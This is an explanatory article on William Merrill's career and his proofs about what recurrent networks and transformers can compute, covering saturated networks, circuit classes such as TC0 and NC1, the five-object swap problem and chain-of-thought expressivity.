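# William Merrill: career and work on what language models can compute

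## Who is William Merrill, and how did he come to study language models mathematically?

William Merrill is a computer scientist who uses mathematical proof to work out what language models can and cannot compute. He is an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a small graduate institute for computer science, and a part-time researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. TTIC says a major focus of his research is theory on the power and limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

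Merrill came to the mathematical study of language models from linguistics as much as from computer science. His CV (Merrill, 2023) begins with a research internship from 2013 to 2015 in a New York University (NYU) laboratory that studies the structure of words. He then went to Yale, where he earned degrees in computer science and linguistics in 2019. His courses there included computability and complexity theory, Old English, Indo-European linguistics and the Voynich manuscript, an undeciphered medieval book. At an undergraduate conference in 2018, he presented an analysis of subordinate clauses based on delayed evaluation, an idea from programming languages.

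### Neural networks as automata

Merrill worked at Yale from 2016 with the linguist Robert Frank and the computer scientist Dana Angluin. Angluin is known for a 1980s algorithm that learns a finite automaton from answers to queries about it, and Merrill's early work centred on automata.

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. A simple example is $a^n b^n$, the set of strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which includes *aabb* but not *aab*. Deciding whether a given string belongs to a language is a computational problem, and we can ask what kind of machine solves it. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular, and $a^n b^n$ is not one of them. An automaton with $k$ states can read anywhere from 0 to $k$ a's, which is $k+1$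 possibilities, so two different numbers of a's, $i$ and $j$, must leave it in the same state. If it accepts $i$ a's followed by $i$ b's, it therefore also accepts $j$ a's followed by $i$ b's, which is not in the language.

Like a finite automaton, a recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence in order and carries a state of fixed size from one step to the next. But an RNN's state is a list of real numbers, and a real number can hold a great deal of information. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an RNN with unlimited precision and unlimited time can simulate any computer. Their theorem has little bearing on the networks people train, which have limited precision and take one step per symbol.

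Merrill's senior thesis, *Sequential neural networks as automata*, took up those more realistic networks. He published the idea in a workshop paper of the same title in August 2019. He studied their expressive power, meaning the set of problems that a network can solve with some setting of its parameters, whether or not training would find that setting. To get a clean answer, he multiplied all the parameters by a number $N$ and let $N$ grow without limit. In this limit, a sigmoid, which normally gives values between 0 and 1, gives only 0 or 1, and a hyperbolic tangent gives only −1 or 1. Merrill called a network in this limit "saturated" and counted a language as accepted if the network's output converges to the right answer on every string.

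With the switches in place, one can more or less read off what each kind of RNN does. A simple RNN with $d$ hidden units, each stuck at −1 or 1, has at most $2^d$ states, so it is a finite automaton and can recognise only regular languages. The LSTM (long short-term memory), for many years the standard RNN for language, has a memory cell that it updates by the rule

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

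where $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates and $\tilde{c}_t$ is a candidate value. In the limit each gate is 0 or 1 and the candidate is −1 or 1, so at every step the cell can go up by one, go down by one, keep its value or start afresh. In other words it is a counter, and a counter is what $a^n b^n$ requires: add one for each a, subtract one for each b, check for zero at the end, and use a little extra state to reject any a that comes after a b. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a popular simplification of the LSTM, has one gate that mixes the old value with the new one. In the limit it either keeps the old value or replaces it, and it can never add the two. So it cannot count, even though on paper it looks very like an LSTM. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav had reported the same contrast in 2018, with trained LSTMs that learned to count and GRUs that did not.

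Merrill had also worked on networks with more memory than this. In 2018 he and six co-authors, including Yiding Hao, Angluin and Frank, trained RNNs with an attached stack on tasks such as reversing a string. A stack is a memory in which the last item in is the first one out. Some of the networks learned the strategy a programmer would use. More complex ones often learned approximate solutions that treated the stack as unstructured storage, and all of them were harder to train than LSTMs. So a network can have the expressive power to solve a problem and still learn to do something else, and proofs about expressive power don't show which will happen.

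### A hierarchy of recurrent networks

From 2019 to 2021 Merrill was a predoctoral researcher at AI2, where he worked with Noah Smith, Roy Schwartz and Goldberg. In 2020 he published *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* with them and with Weiss and Yahav. The paper classifies the saturated networks by two properties.

One is memory, measured as the number of bits needed to store the state after $n$ symbols. That number is constant for a simple RNN or a GRU. It grows with the logarithm of $n$ for an LSTM, because a counter that has taken $n$ steps has only about $2n$ possible values, and in proportion to $n$ for an RNN with a stack. A GRU therefore has too little memory to recognize the language $a^n b^n$, which an LSTM can recognize by counting.

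The other distinction is between networks that have the same amount of memory. The QRNN (quasi-recurrent neural network) is a faster relative of the LSTM, and both can count. The QRNN's gates depend only on the last few input symbols, while an LSTM's gates also depend on its own previous state. Merrill and his co-authors proved that, because of this difference, a weighted finite automaton can describe the QRNN's updates but not, in general, the LSTM's. Such an automaton gives every string a number by adding up the weights of the paths the string can take through it.

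A counter that goes up on each a, goes down on each b and never drops below zero shows this. After $i$ a's and $j$ b's it holds $\max(i-j, 0)$. These values form a table with a row for each $i$ and a column for each $j$. For every $k$, the first $k$ rows and columns (starting from one a and no b's) have ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, so the $k$ rows are linearly independent. A weighted automaton with $m$ states can produce a table with at most $m$ linearly independent rows. So no weighted automaton, however large, can compute this function, but an LSTM can, because its gates can detect that the counter has reached zero.

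These results apply to saturated networks, but real networks have finite weights. Merrill and his co-authors conjectured that the results extend to ordinary networks, and supported this by training ordinary RNNs on formal languages, where the results fitted the hierarchy. In 2021, a study he published with Vivek Ramanujan, Goldberg, Schwartz and Smith gave another reason to take the idealisation seriously, this time for transformers. A transformer processes all positions of a text in parallel, through a fixed number of layers, and uses attention to pass information between positions. The five researchers found that the parameters of transformers, including Google's large T5 model, grow steadily in magnitude during training, and proved that such growth pushes a network towards its saturated form. This is evidence that transformers tend towards saturation, but it doesn't show that any particular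 trained model is saturated enough for the theorems to describe it exactly.

In a single-author paper from 2020, Merrill also proved that a machine with counters can check the grammar of logical formulas but cannot work out whether they are true. When the operator comes first, as in "and 1 0", the machine can check the grammar by counting how many arguments are still missing. To find the truth value, it also has to store which operators still need arguments. There are $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ operators, each "and" or "or", and the machine would have to distinguish them all to evaluate every formula correctly. But a counter machine has only polynomially many configurations after $n$ steps. A network that counts could therefore do perfectly on a test of syntax without capturing what the formulas mean.

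His 2021 paper *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (natural language processing) explained the background to this field for other researchers. He kept working a little longer on extracting automata from trained networks, which would make the networks easier to interpret. In 2022, he and Nikolaos Tsilivis developed a method that recovered the correct automaton from RNNs trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages. Surprisingly, the method worked better on networks that kept training after they had learned their language perfectly, because the extra training compressed their internal states.

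### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Merrill began his second line of work in the same years. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, with no link to the world, cannot learn meaning. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and Smith turned part of that dispute into a problem with a provable answer.

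They started from the idea that text contains indirect evidence about meaning. Programmers, for example, write assertions, lines of code stating that two expressions have the same value, and a reader can learn from these without running the code. To give a learner as much of this evidence as possible, the four researchers imagined that it could query an oracle, any finite number of times, about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must then write down a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't use the oracle, receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide whether the expressions mean the same thing there. If the second program is always right, the learner has "emulated" the meaning of the language. This is a fairly modest standard, since the learner never has to find out what any expression refers to.

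The learner succeeds when a language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value in every context, as "2 + 3" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all expressions in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the given expression, and uses the first match as the representation. Expressions with the same value therefore get the same representation, and the search always stops because every expression equals itself.

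Without transparency, the learner can fail no matter how much computing power it has. In outline, suppose an expression is true in contexts numbered up to some limit $m$ and false after that, where $m$ differs between languages and is infinite in one of them. The learner does not know which language it is learning. It asks finitely many questions, so it checks only finitely many contexts, and some language with a finite $m$ agrees with the language with infinite $m$ on all of them. The learner therefore produces the same representation for both languages, which is wrong for one of them.

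Words such as "here", pronouns and variables in code all change value with context, so the second case is closer to ordinary language. But the theorem is only about models that get every expression right, in every context, for every language in a class designed to be hard. A model that gets meaning right nearly all of the time would not contradict it. Experiments that Zhaofeng Wu published with Merrill, Smith and others in 2023 suggest that the distinction still matters in practice. Language models trained on an artificial transparent language learned which expressions were equivalent, but they did worse when the researchers changed only whether values depended on context.

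The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people try to be informative and avoid saying what is already obvious. At NYU, Merrill worked with Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen to study what a language model could learn from text written by speakers who follow such principles exactly. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), they assumed an ideal model, one that knows the true probability of every text, and looked for entailment. One sentence entails another if it cannot be true without the other also being true.

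The test they derived compares two ratios. Suppose that a speaker prefers texts that tell the listener more and cost less effort, and that sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$. Once the speaker has said $x$, adding $y$ brings no new information, only the cost of saying it. The same is true of saying $y$ twice. So

$$\frac{P(x \text{, then } y)}{P(x \text{, then stop})} = \frac{P(y \text{, then } y)}{P(y \text{, then stop})}$$

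If $x$ does not entail $y$, then $y$ may be new information and worth the effort of saying, and the left-hand side should be larger. In this idealised setting, entailment can be recovered from text probabilities alone. This is compatible with the negative theorem of 2021, because the speakers' habits give the learner evidence that the earlier one didn't have. The result's weakness is that it depends heavily on the speakers. The test also uses the probability of a sentence repeated word for word, which hardly ever occurs in real text, so estimating that probability by counting would take an enormous corpus.

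Merrill, Wu, Norihito Naka, Yoon Kim and Linzen tried the test on real language models in 2024. Across many models and datasets, a version of it predicted entailment between natural sentences well above chance, though far from perfectly. But a high score, which in theory should have counted against entailment, was a sign of it. They attributed this to the theory's model of the speaker. People repeat themselves more than the theory allows, for instance when they explain something or state a conclusion that already follows from what they have said. The result is decent evidence that next-word prediction picks up something about entailment, but it is also evidence against the 2022 theory's account of why.

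### New York, AI2 again and Chicago

Merrill had started his PhD at NYU's Center for Data Science in 2021, advised by Linzen, who studies language in both people and neural networks. On his homepage at the time, he described his aim as developing theory about "what language models can do, as well as what they can't".

The same year, Merrill began working with Ashish Sabharwal, a researcher at AI2, with whom he proved most of his theorems about transformers. Their first joint paper, written with Smith, extended the idea of saturation from RNNs to transformers. Soon afterwards, in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass, without assuming saturation. Merrill also kept working with Smith. In 2024, they and Yanai Elazar measured how much of the text that language models generate is copied from training data, using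 a kind of finite automaton to index the corpus. Sequences of more than four words were less often new in the models' text than in text written by people, while shorter sequences were more often new.

Merrill received a graduate research fellowship from the National Science Foundation in 2022, and he also held a PhD fellowship from the investment firm Two Sigma. In 2023, at the International Conference on Grammatical Inference (ICGI), he gave the first tutorial in an annual invited series named after Angluin. A year later he was one of eight presenters of a tutorial on the formal analysis of language models at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Computational Expressivity of Neural Language Models* (Butoi, Chan and colleagues, 2024) is the overview of that tutorial.

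Two papers that Merrill co-wrote have won awards at ACL. In 2024, the report on OLMo, AI2's open language model, won the prize for best theme paper. It has more than forty authors, with Dirk Groeneveld as first author. In 2025, a study of pretraining on formal languages won an outstanding paper award. NYU lists its authors as Michael Hu, Jackson Petty, Chuan Shi, Merrill and Linzen.

By June 2025 Merrill had finished his doctorate and returned to AI2 as a Young Investigator, a postdoctoral position. That month TTIC announced that it had hired him as one of three tenure-track assistant professors, to start in autumn 2026. In October 2026 TTIC reported that he had received a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving "to decode AI reasoning". He has three papers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, in December 2026. One, with Sophie Hao, is about how to train language models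 for profit. The other two are with Yanhong Li and others. One is about models that mix transformer layers with recurrent ones, and the other is about how efficiently transformers can carry out algorithms when they write down their intermediate steps.

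## What did he prove about a transformer that must answer at once?

The automata that Merrill had used for RNNs suit transformers badly, because transformers work in parallel. Sabharwal had studied complexity theory before he moved into AI. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* quotes him as saying that with a model this simple, "there must be some limitations that one can just nail down". He and Merrill looked for these limitations using circuits, a standard model of parallel computation.

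### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

A circuit is a loop-free network of simple logic gates. Each gate computes its output from input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate gives the answer. To check whether a five-bit string contains two 1s in a row, a circuit can use four AND gates, one for each pair of neighbours, and an OR gate that combines their outputs. The AND gates don't depend on each other, so they can all work at once. On an ideal parallel machine, the running time is the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The circuit's size is its total number of gates.

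A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. Theorists classify problems by how fast the circuits must grow with $n$.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can take majority votes over any number of inputs. Majority votes let these circuits count, add up $n$ numbers, multiply and divide. If the gates are only AND, OR and NOT, the circuits solve a smaller class, AC0, and can't decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s.

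In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of $n$, so doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of steps. That is enough depth to compute a majority vote with two-input gates, so NC1 contains all of TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0.

### From saturated attention to log precision

At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average of the values at all positions. Michael Hahn, and later Hao, Angluin and Frank, had studied hard attention, where all the weight goes to a single position. They showed that transformers with hard attention can recognize only languages in AC0. Trained transformers can count, so this model was too weak to describe them.

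Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, let an attention head split its weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. A head that scores every position the same therefore averages over the whole input, and one comparison then decides whether 1s outnumber 0s. They also trained one-layer transformers on this problem, using strings that averaged about 50 symbols, and tested them on strings up to five times as long. The networks could learn the task, but those without position information generalised best, and the standard sinusoidal encoding of position did worse than one learned in training. All the networks were expressive enough to solve the problem, so these differences came from learning.

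What a transformer can compute depends on how it stores numbers. With exact fractions, one layer of saturated attention can recognise any formal language. Each position $i$ contributes $1/p_i$ if its bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime. The denominator of the sum is then the product of the primes whose positions hold a 1. The sum therefore encodes the whole string, and the next function in the network, which may be any function, can decode it and return the right answer. Merrill and his co-authors took this as a sign that the assumptions were unrealistic. They switched to floating-point numbers, whose denominators are powers of 2, and proved that every value in the network fits in a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n is the length of the input, and that saturated transformers solve only problems in TC0.

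This left two gaps. Real transformers compute their attention weights with the softmax function, which uses exponentials, and the proof couldn't bound the size of the results. The proof also allowed the circuits for different input lengths to have nothing in common. A family like that can have the answer to an uncomputable question built into each circuit, so the class includes problems no computer can solve.

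In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal closed both gaps. Their main assumption is log precision: every number in the transformer, including intermediate results, has at most $c \log n$ bits for some constant $c$, and computing it takes no more memory than that. Attention can follow any pattern, softmax included. They also proved the bound for uniform TC0, where a single program with very little memory must be able to print the circuit for any given length. (*Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) gives the uniform bound for saturated attention too.)

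The precision is set to $\log n$ because writing down a position in a text of $n$ tokens takes about $\log n$ bits. A vector with log precision can therefore point to other places in the text but can't store all of it. This roughly matches practice, where GPT-3, for example, read up to 2,048 tokens with numbers of 16 or 32 bits.

Real networks have a fixed precision, however long the text. The upper bound still holds for them, since log precision is the more generous assumption on long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) pointed out in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that fixed precision also prevents a head from averaging over a long enough text. To average $n$ tokens, the head gives each a weight of $1/n$, which eventually rounds to zero when the number of bits is fixed. They estimate that this happens at around $10^8$ tokens for 16-bit numbers, which is beyond usual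 context lengths, but at only about 2,000 for 8-bit numbers. Log precision has since become a common assumption in the field, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) use it in their August survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

### Why the circuit stays shallow

The proof turns each part of a transformer into a circuit and adds up the depths. Its main tool is a lookup table. A function that takes $c \log n$ bits has only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs. A circuit can compute it with one AND gate per input, which outputs 1 only on that input, and one OR gate per output bit. Counting the NOT gates, this circuit has depth 3 and polynomial size, no matter how complicated the function is. The numbers have to be short because the same table for $n$-bit numbers would need $2^n$ rows.

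One layer, at one position $i$, then goes as follows:

1. Compute the attention score between $i$ and every position $j$. Each score depends on two short vectors, so a lookup table of depth 3 is enough, and all the tables work in parallel.
2. Add up the scores, so that the weights can be normalised. This has $n$ inputs, too many for a table, but threshold gates can do it in some constant depth $d_\oplus$. (The addition drops very small terms, as real hardware does, and so the sum stays short.)
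3. Divide each score by that sum and multiply it by the vector at $j$, with another table of depth 3.
4. Add up the results, again in depth $d_\oplus$.
5. Apply the feedforward network, which is one more table of depth 3.

A layer therefore adds $9 + 2d_\oplus$ to the depth. Turning the tokens into vectors at the start costs 3, so a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

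The length $n$ doesn't appear in this formula. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper, which puts the transformer in TC0. For the uniform version, Merrill and Sabharwal pad pieces of the same type to the same size. A program can then work out which gates to connect by keeping a few counters.

For any fixed depth, they constructed a transformer that can evaluate every threshold circuit of that depth if the circuit is written out in its input. They didn't show that transformers can solve everything in TC0.

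The paper on logic gives the same limit in a more readable form. First-order logic makes statements about the positions in a string with "for all" and "there exists", and Merrill and Sabharwal used a version that also has a majority quantifier, $\mathsf{M}$, meaning "for at least half of the positions". The language $a^n b^n$, for example, comes out as

$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i) \;\land\; \mathsf{M}j.\,b(j) \;\land\; \neg\exists k,\ell.\,\big(a(k) \land b(\ell) \land \ell < k\big).$$

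For example, a sentence of this logic can require that at least half of the symbols are a's and at least half are b's, so that there are equally many of each, and that no b comes before an a. They proved that for every log-precision transformer, a single sentence of this logic gives the same answer as the transformer on every input. They believe that many sentences correspond to no such transformer. The proof also implies that we can reduce a transformer's entire pass to one division of whole numbers, in which one bit of the quotient is the transformer's answer.

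### Five objects and a list of swaps

Five objects start in the row A B C D E, and the task is to find their order after a list of instructions such as "swap places 1 and 2". Swapping places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5 gives B A C D E, then B C A D E, then B C A E D. Doing the swap of 2 and 3 first gives A C B D E, then C A B D E, then C A B E D. The same swaps can give a different result in a different order. If order made no difference, counting how often each swap occurs would be enough, which threshold gates do easily.

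Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can solve this problem, and so can an RNN. A circuit can solve it in logarithmic depth. It replaces each pair of neighbouring swaps with a single equivalent rearrangement, then repeats this on the results until one rearrangement is left. Each round halves the list, so $n$ swaps take about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The problem is therefore in NC1.

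In the 1980s David Barrington proved that it is also NC1-complete, meaning that a simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into this one. The idea is to build logic gates out of swaps. If we swap places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then repeat both swaps in the same order, A B C D E becomes C A B D E. But if we leave out both copies of either swap, the remaining two cancel and the order stays A B C D E. The order changes only if both swaps are present, so this list acts as an AND gate. Barrington nested the trick, using rearrangements of all five objects in place of single swaps. Each level of nesting makes the list four times longer, so a circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes a list of length $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$, which is polynomial. With four objects or fewer, deep enough nesting always cancels out, which is why the example has five.

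So a constant-depth threshold circuit for the swap problem would give one for every problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer can track five objects through swap lists of every length in one pass. This limit matters beyond shuffling because many other tasks, such as running a finite automaton or evaluating a Boolean expression, reduce to composing permutations.

### Are the assumptions still unproved?

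Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound is a theorem, but most of the specific impossibility results depend on an unproved separation between classes. The known relations for uniform classes are

$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{P} \subseteq \mathsf{NP},$$

where L is what a computer can solve with logarithmic memory, P is what it can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Solving systems of linear equations, or deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string, is out of reach if TC0 differs from P. For satisfiability, the question whether some assignment makes a logical formula true, it is enough that TC0 differs from NP. The swap problem depends on the strongest of these assumptions. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would settle all of them, while the results on linear equations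 and satisfiability could survive even if the two classes turned out to be equal.

AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not this one. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), which relies on a circuit separation for its own hardness result, listed that separation as unproved. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, including a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none of these solutions brings P versus NP any closer to being resolved.

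The closest result came in November, when Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proof shows that the permanent, a formula like the determinant but without the minus signs, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. The permanent is also the only problem that the logic paper rules out for transformers without relying on an unproved assumption. But Anthropic's result is about circuits that do algebra, which may be much weaker than circuits that manipulate bits. Fortnow concludes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

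Widely held beliefs in complexity theory are probably weaker evidence than they seemed a year ago. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow any algorithm for satisfiability must be, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Merrill's results don't use that hypothesis, and the new algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time, so it doesn't bring satisfiability into TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had suggested a way to look for evidence against the belief that TC0 and NC1 differ. They proposed training a transformer on a problem that theorists believe separates the two classes and checking whether it generalises perfectly to harder instances. Perfect generalisation would suggest, though not prove, that the problem was in TC0 all along.

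### The parallelism tradeoff

A transformer is quick to train because it can process all positions of a training text at once, which made it practical to train very large models. The proof uses the same property, since a computation that runs in a fixed number of parallel steps is shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal proposed that this tradeoff is general, and that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. An RNN can solve the swap problem because it works one step at a time, which also makes it slow to train.

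They called the idea speculative, and it is much less certain than the theorem, which covers only transformers. They also said the limits might be useful, because a network with fewer possible solutions might learn more easily, but they had no evidence for this.

Merrill summarized the theorem's practical consequence for Quanta by saying that transformers are "quite weak" if you give them an input and expect the answer immediately. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps, because that model feeds its own output back in.

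### What the limit means for trained models

The theorem concerns exact solutions at every input length, so a transformer that fails by that standard could still be right nearly all the time. Daniel Hsu, a machine learning researcher at Columbia University, told Quanta, "There might be special cases of the problem that it could handle just fine." For instance, if a list only ever swaps places 1 and 2 or places 3 and 4, the order of the swaps makes no difference, and counting each kind of swap is enough.

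A transformer may also avoid the limit when its inputs are short. Combining swaps in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ swaps, so a transformer that could do one round per layer would manage around a thousand swaps with ten layers and a million with twenty. The theorem gives no length at which a particular model must start to fail, and for some problems that length could be greater than anyone needs.

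In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to predict the order of objects after a series of swaps and then examined how they did it. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One closely resembles the pairwise method, which Merrill and others had used in their theoretical work. The other first determines whether the number of swaps was even or odd. This rules out half of the possible orders, because every swap turns an even rearrangement into an odd one or the reverse. The model then uses a pairwise computation to choose among the rest.

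This is encouraging for the theory, because training found a solution that uses a limited number of layers well. But models with the purely pairwise method tended to learn faster and generalise better than those with the shortcut, and the theorems don't predict which method a model will learn. Li and colleagues could push models towards either method by first training them on an intermediate task that encouraged or discouraged the shortcut.

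## How much does a transformer gain from writing intermediate steps?

A language model reads each token it writes before writing the next. If it writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate text before its answer, the result of one pass through its layers becomes input to the next pass. Each token therefore makes the computation deeper, so the model can exceed the limit on a single pass.

Guhao Feng and colleagues at Peking University showed in May 2023 that writing intermediate steps lets transformers solve some maths problems that they probably can't solve in one pass. That October, Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* showed how the gain depends on the number of steps. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma, who studied the same question in parallel, proved that a transformer can evaluate a circuit of any depth if it writes about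 one token per gate.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

Let $t$ be the number of tokens that a transformer writes on an input of length $n$, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ be the problems that some transformer can solve this way. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n), \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2).$$

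TIME and SPACE are the classes of problems that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve within a given amount of time or memory. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

| Tokens written | What some transformer can solve | What no transformer can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| about $\log n$ | nothing known beyond a single pass | logarithmic memory (L), later tightened to TC0 |
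| about $n$ | every regular language, and everything a Turing machine solves in linear time | linear memory, and roughly quadratic time |
| polynomial in $n$ | everything in P | P |

The upper limits have short proofs. A computer that simulates the transformer runs $n+t$ passes and compares each token with at most $n+t$ others, which takes about $(n+t)^2$ operations. To save memory, it can store only the written tokens and recompute everything else. Each pass is in TC0, so it then needs only logarithmic memory.

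A linear chain lets a transformer solve the swap problem by writing the current order after every swap. Each of the 120 possible orders can have its own token. At each step, attention fetches the next swap and the feedforward network looks up the new order in a table. The same method can simulate any finite automaton. With about $n^2$ tokens, a transformer can search a graph for a path between two points, and with polynomially many it can solve systems of linear equations. The match with P in the last row was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class.

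Today's reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass does not apply to them. They can still fail, because training may not find the parameters that the lower bounds prove exist.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task*, using a version of the swap problem with 60 possible answers. Small transformers that had learned to write the running result solved every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the running results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing gives (1.7%). Models that wrote only some of the running results never got above chance. This failure probably comes from training, since a single pass is powerful enough to combine a few rearrangements.

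Larger models did much worse than the theory permits. On the same problem stated in words, the open model Qwen3-32B used its full chain of thought and got 62% right with four rearrangements and 29% with eight. With filler in place of the chain of thought, it got at most 3% right.

### How written steps simulate a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed set of internal states. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer keeps a list of the machine's edits because it can't go back and change tokens to keep a copy of the tape up to date. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved.

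The transformer can reconstruct everything else from this list. The head's position is the sum of its past moves, and the symbol in a cell is the last one written there. Here are four moves on a blank tape, starting at position 0, and the beginning of a fifth:

| Step | Head position | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | blank | X | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | blank | Y | −1 |
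| 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | X, from step 1 | Z | +1 |
| 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | Y, from step 2 | Y | −1 |
| 5 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 | Z, from step 3 | | |

At step 5, two earlier tokens hold a symbol for position 0. The transformer must pick Z, the more recent one.

Comparing positions is the hard part. Attention computes averages, so after $i$ steps it gives the head's position divided by $i$. A head at position 2 shows up as 0.2 after ten steps and 0.1 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with a trick they call the layer-norm hash, which represents a number $x$ as

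$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}.$$

Transformers already contain a normalisation step that rescales vectors to a standard length. If attention supplies $x/i$ and $1/i$, the rescaling cancels the $i$ and leaves $\phi(x)$. The match between two positions $q$ and $k$ is then

$$\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k) = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},$$

which is 1 if $q=k$ and less than 1 otherwise, because $(q^2+1)(k^2+1)-(qk+1)^2=(q-k)^2$. Attention therefore scores the tokens at the right position highest, and an extra term in the score favours the latest of them.

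Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic had already proved that an idealised transformer can simulate a Turing machine, but they relied on unusual position information and left out normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal's version is closer to practice, though it still uses saturated attention and lets each layer normalise a chosen part of its input, whereas standard transformers normalise the whole vector. The upper limits hold without these assumptions.

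### From Turing machines to ordinary programs

An algorithm can take many more steps on a Turing machine than on a real computer, because a Turing machine's head moves along the tape one cell at a time, while a real computer can jump straight to any memory address. Sorting $n$ items takes about $n \log n$ steps with such jumps, but simulating those steps on a Turing machine can take about $n^2 \log n$. In general, a transformer that simulates a program of $t$ steps through a Turing machine can need $t^2$ tokens.

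In June 2026, Li, Svete and colleagues, including Merrill and Sabharwal, removed most of this overhead in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*. They modelled a program as a Word RAM, an idealised computer that can read or write any memory address in one step and does arithmetic on numbers of about $\log(n+t)$ bits. They proved that a chain of about $t \log^2(n+t)$ tokens is enough to simulate such a program.

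For 10,000 program steps on 1,000 items, $\log_2(11{,}000)$ is about 13.4, so the new construction needs about 1.8 million tokens. The route through a Turing machine needs 100 million. Both figures ignore constant factors. If the program doesn't multiply or divide, the new construction's count has one fewer logarithmic factor and drops to about 134,000.

The construction also uses a list of edits. Every time the program changes its memory, the transformer writes the address and the new value in binary. To read an address, the transformer uses attention to find the latest entry for it. This can't be improved much, because writing a number of $\log(n+t)$ bits in a fixed alphabet takes about that many tokens.

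Li and colleagues proved the result for three variants of the transformer: those whose layers get slightly wider as the input grows, those that write vectors in place of words, and hybrids with a recurrent layer. They left open whether it also holds for a standard transformer of fixed width.

### Why a short chain adds little

A chain of logarithmic length gives the transformer extra passes, but a circuit can do without them by trying every possible chain at once. Suppose the transformer writes $2 \log_2 n$ tokens and has only two symbols to choose from. There are then

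$$2^{2\log_2 n} = n^2$$

possible chains. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is about 20 tokens and a million chains.

The circuit contains a separate part for each chain. Each part checks, for every token in its chain, whether the transformer would have written that token after the ones before it. Each check takes a single pass, and all the checks can run in parallel, so the depth stays constant. Exactly one chain passes all its checks, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. The size stays polynomial, and a larger vocabulary only raises the polynomial's exponent. With 1,000 tokens, there would be $2^{1000}$ chains, far too many for this method.

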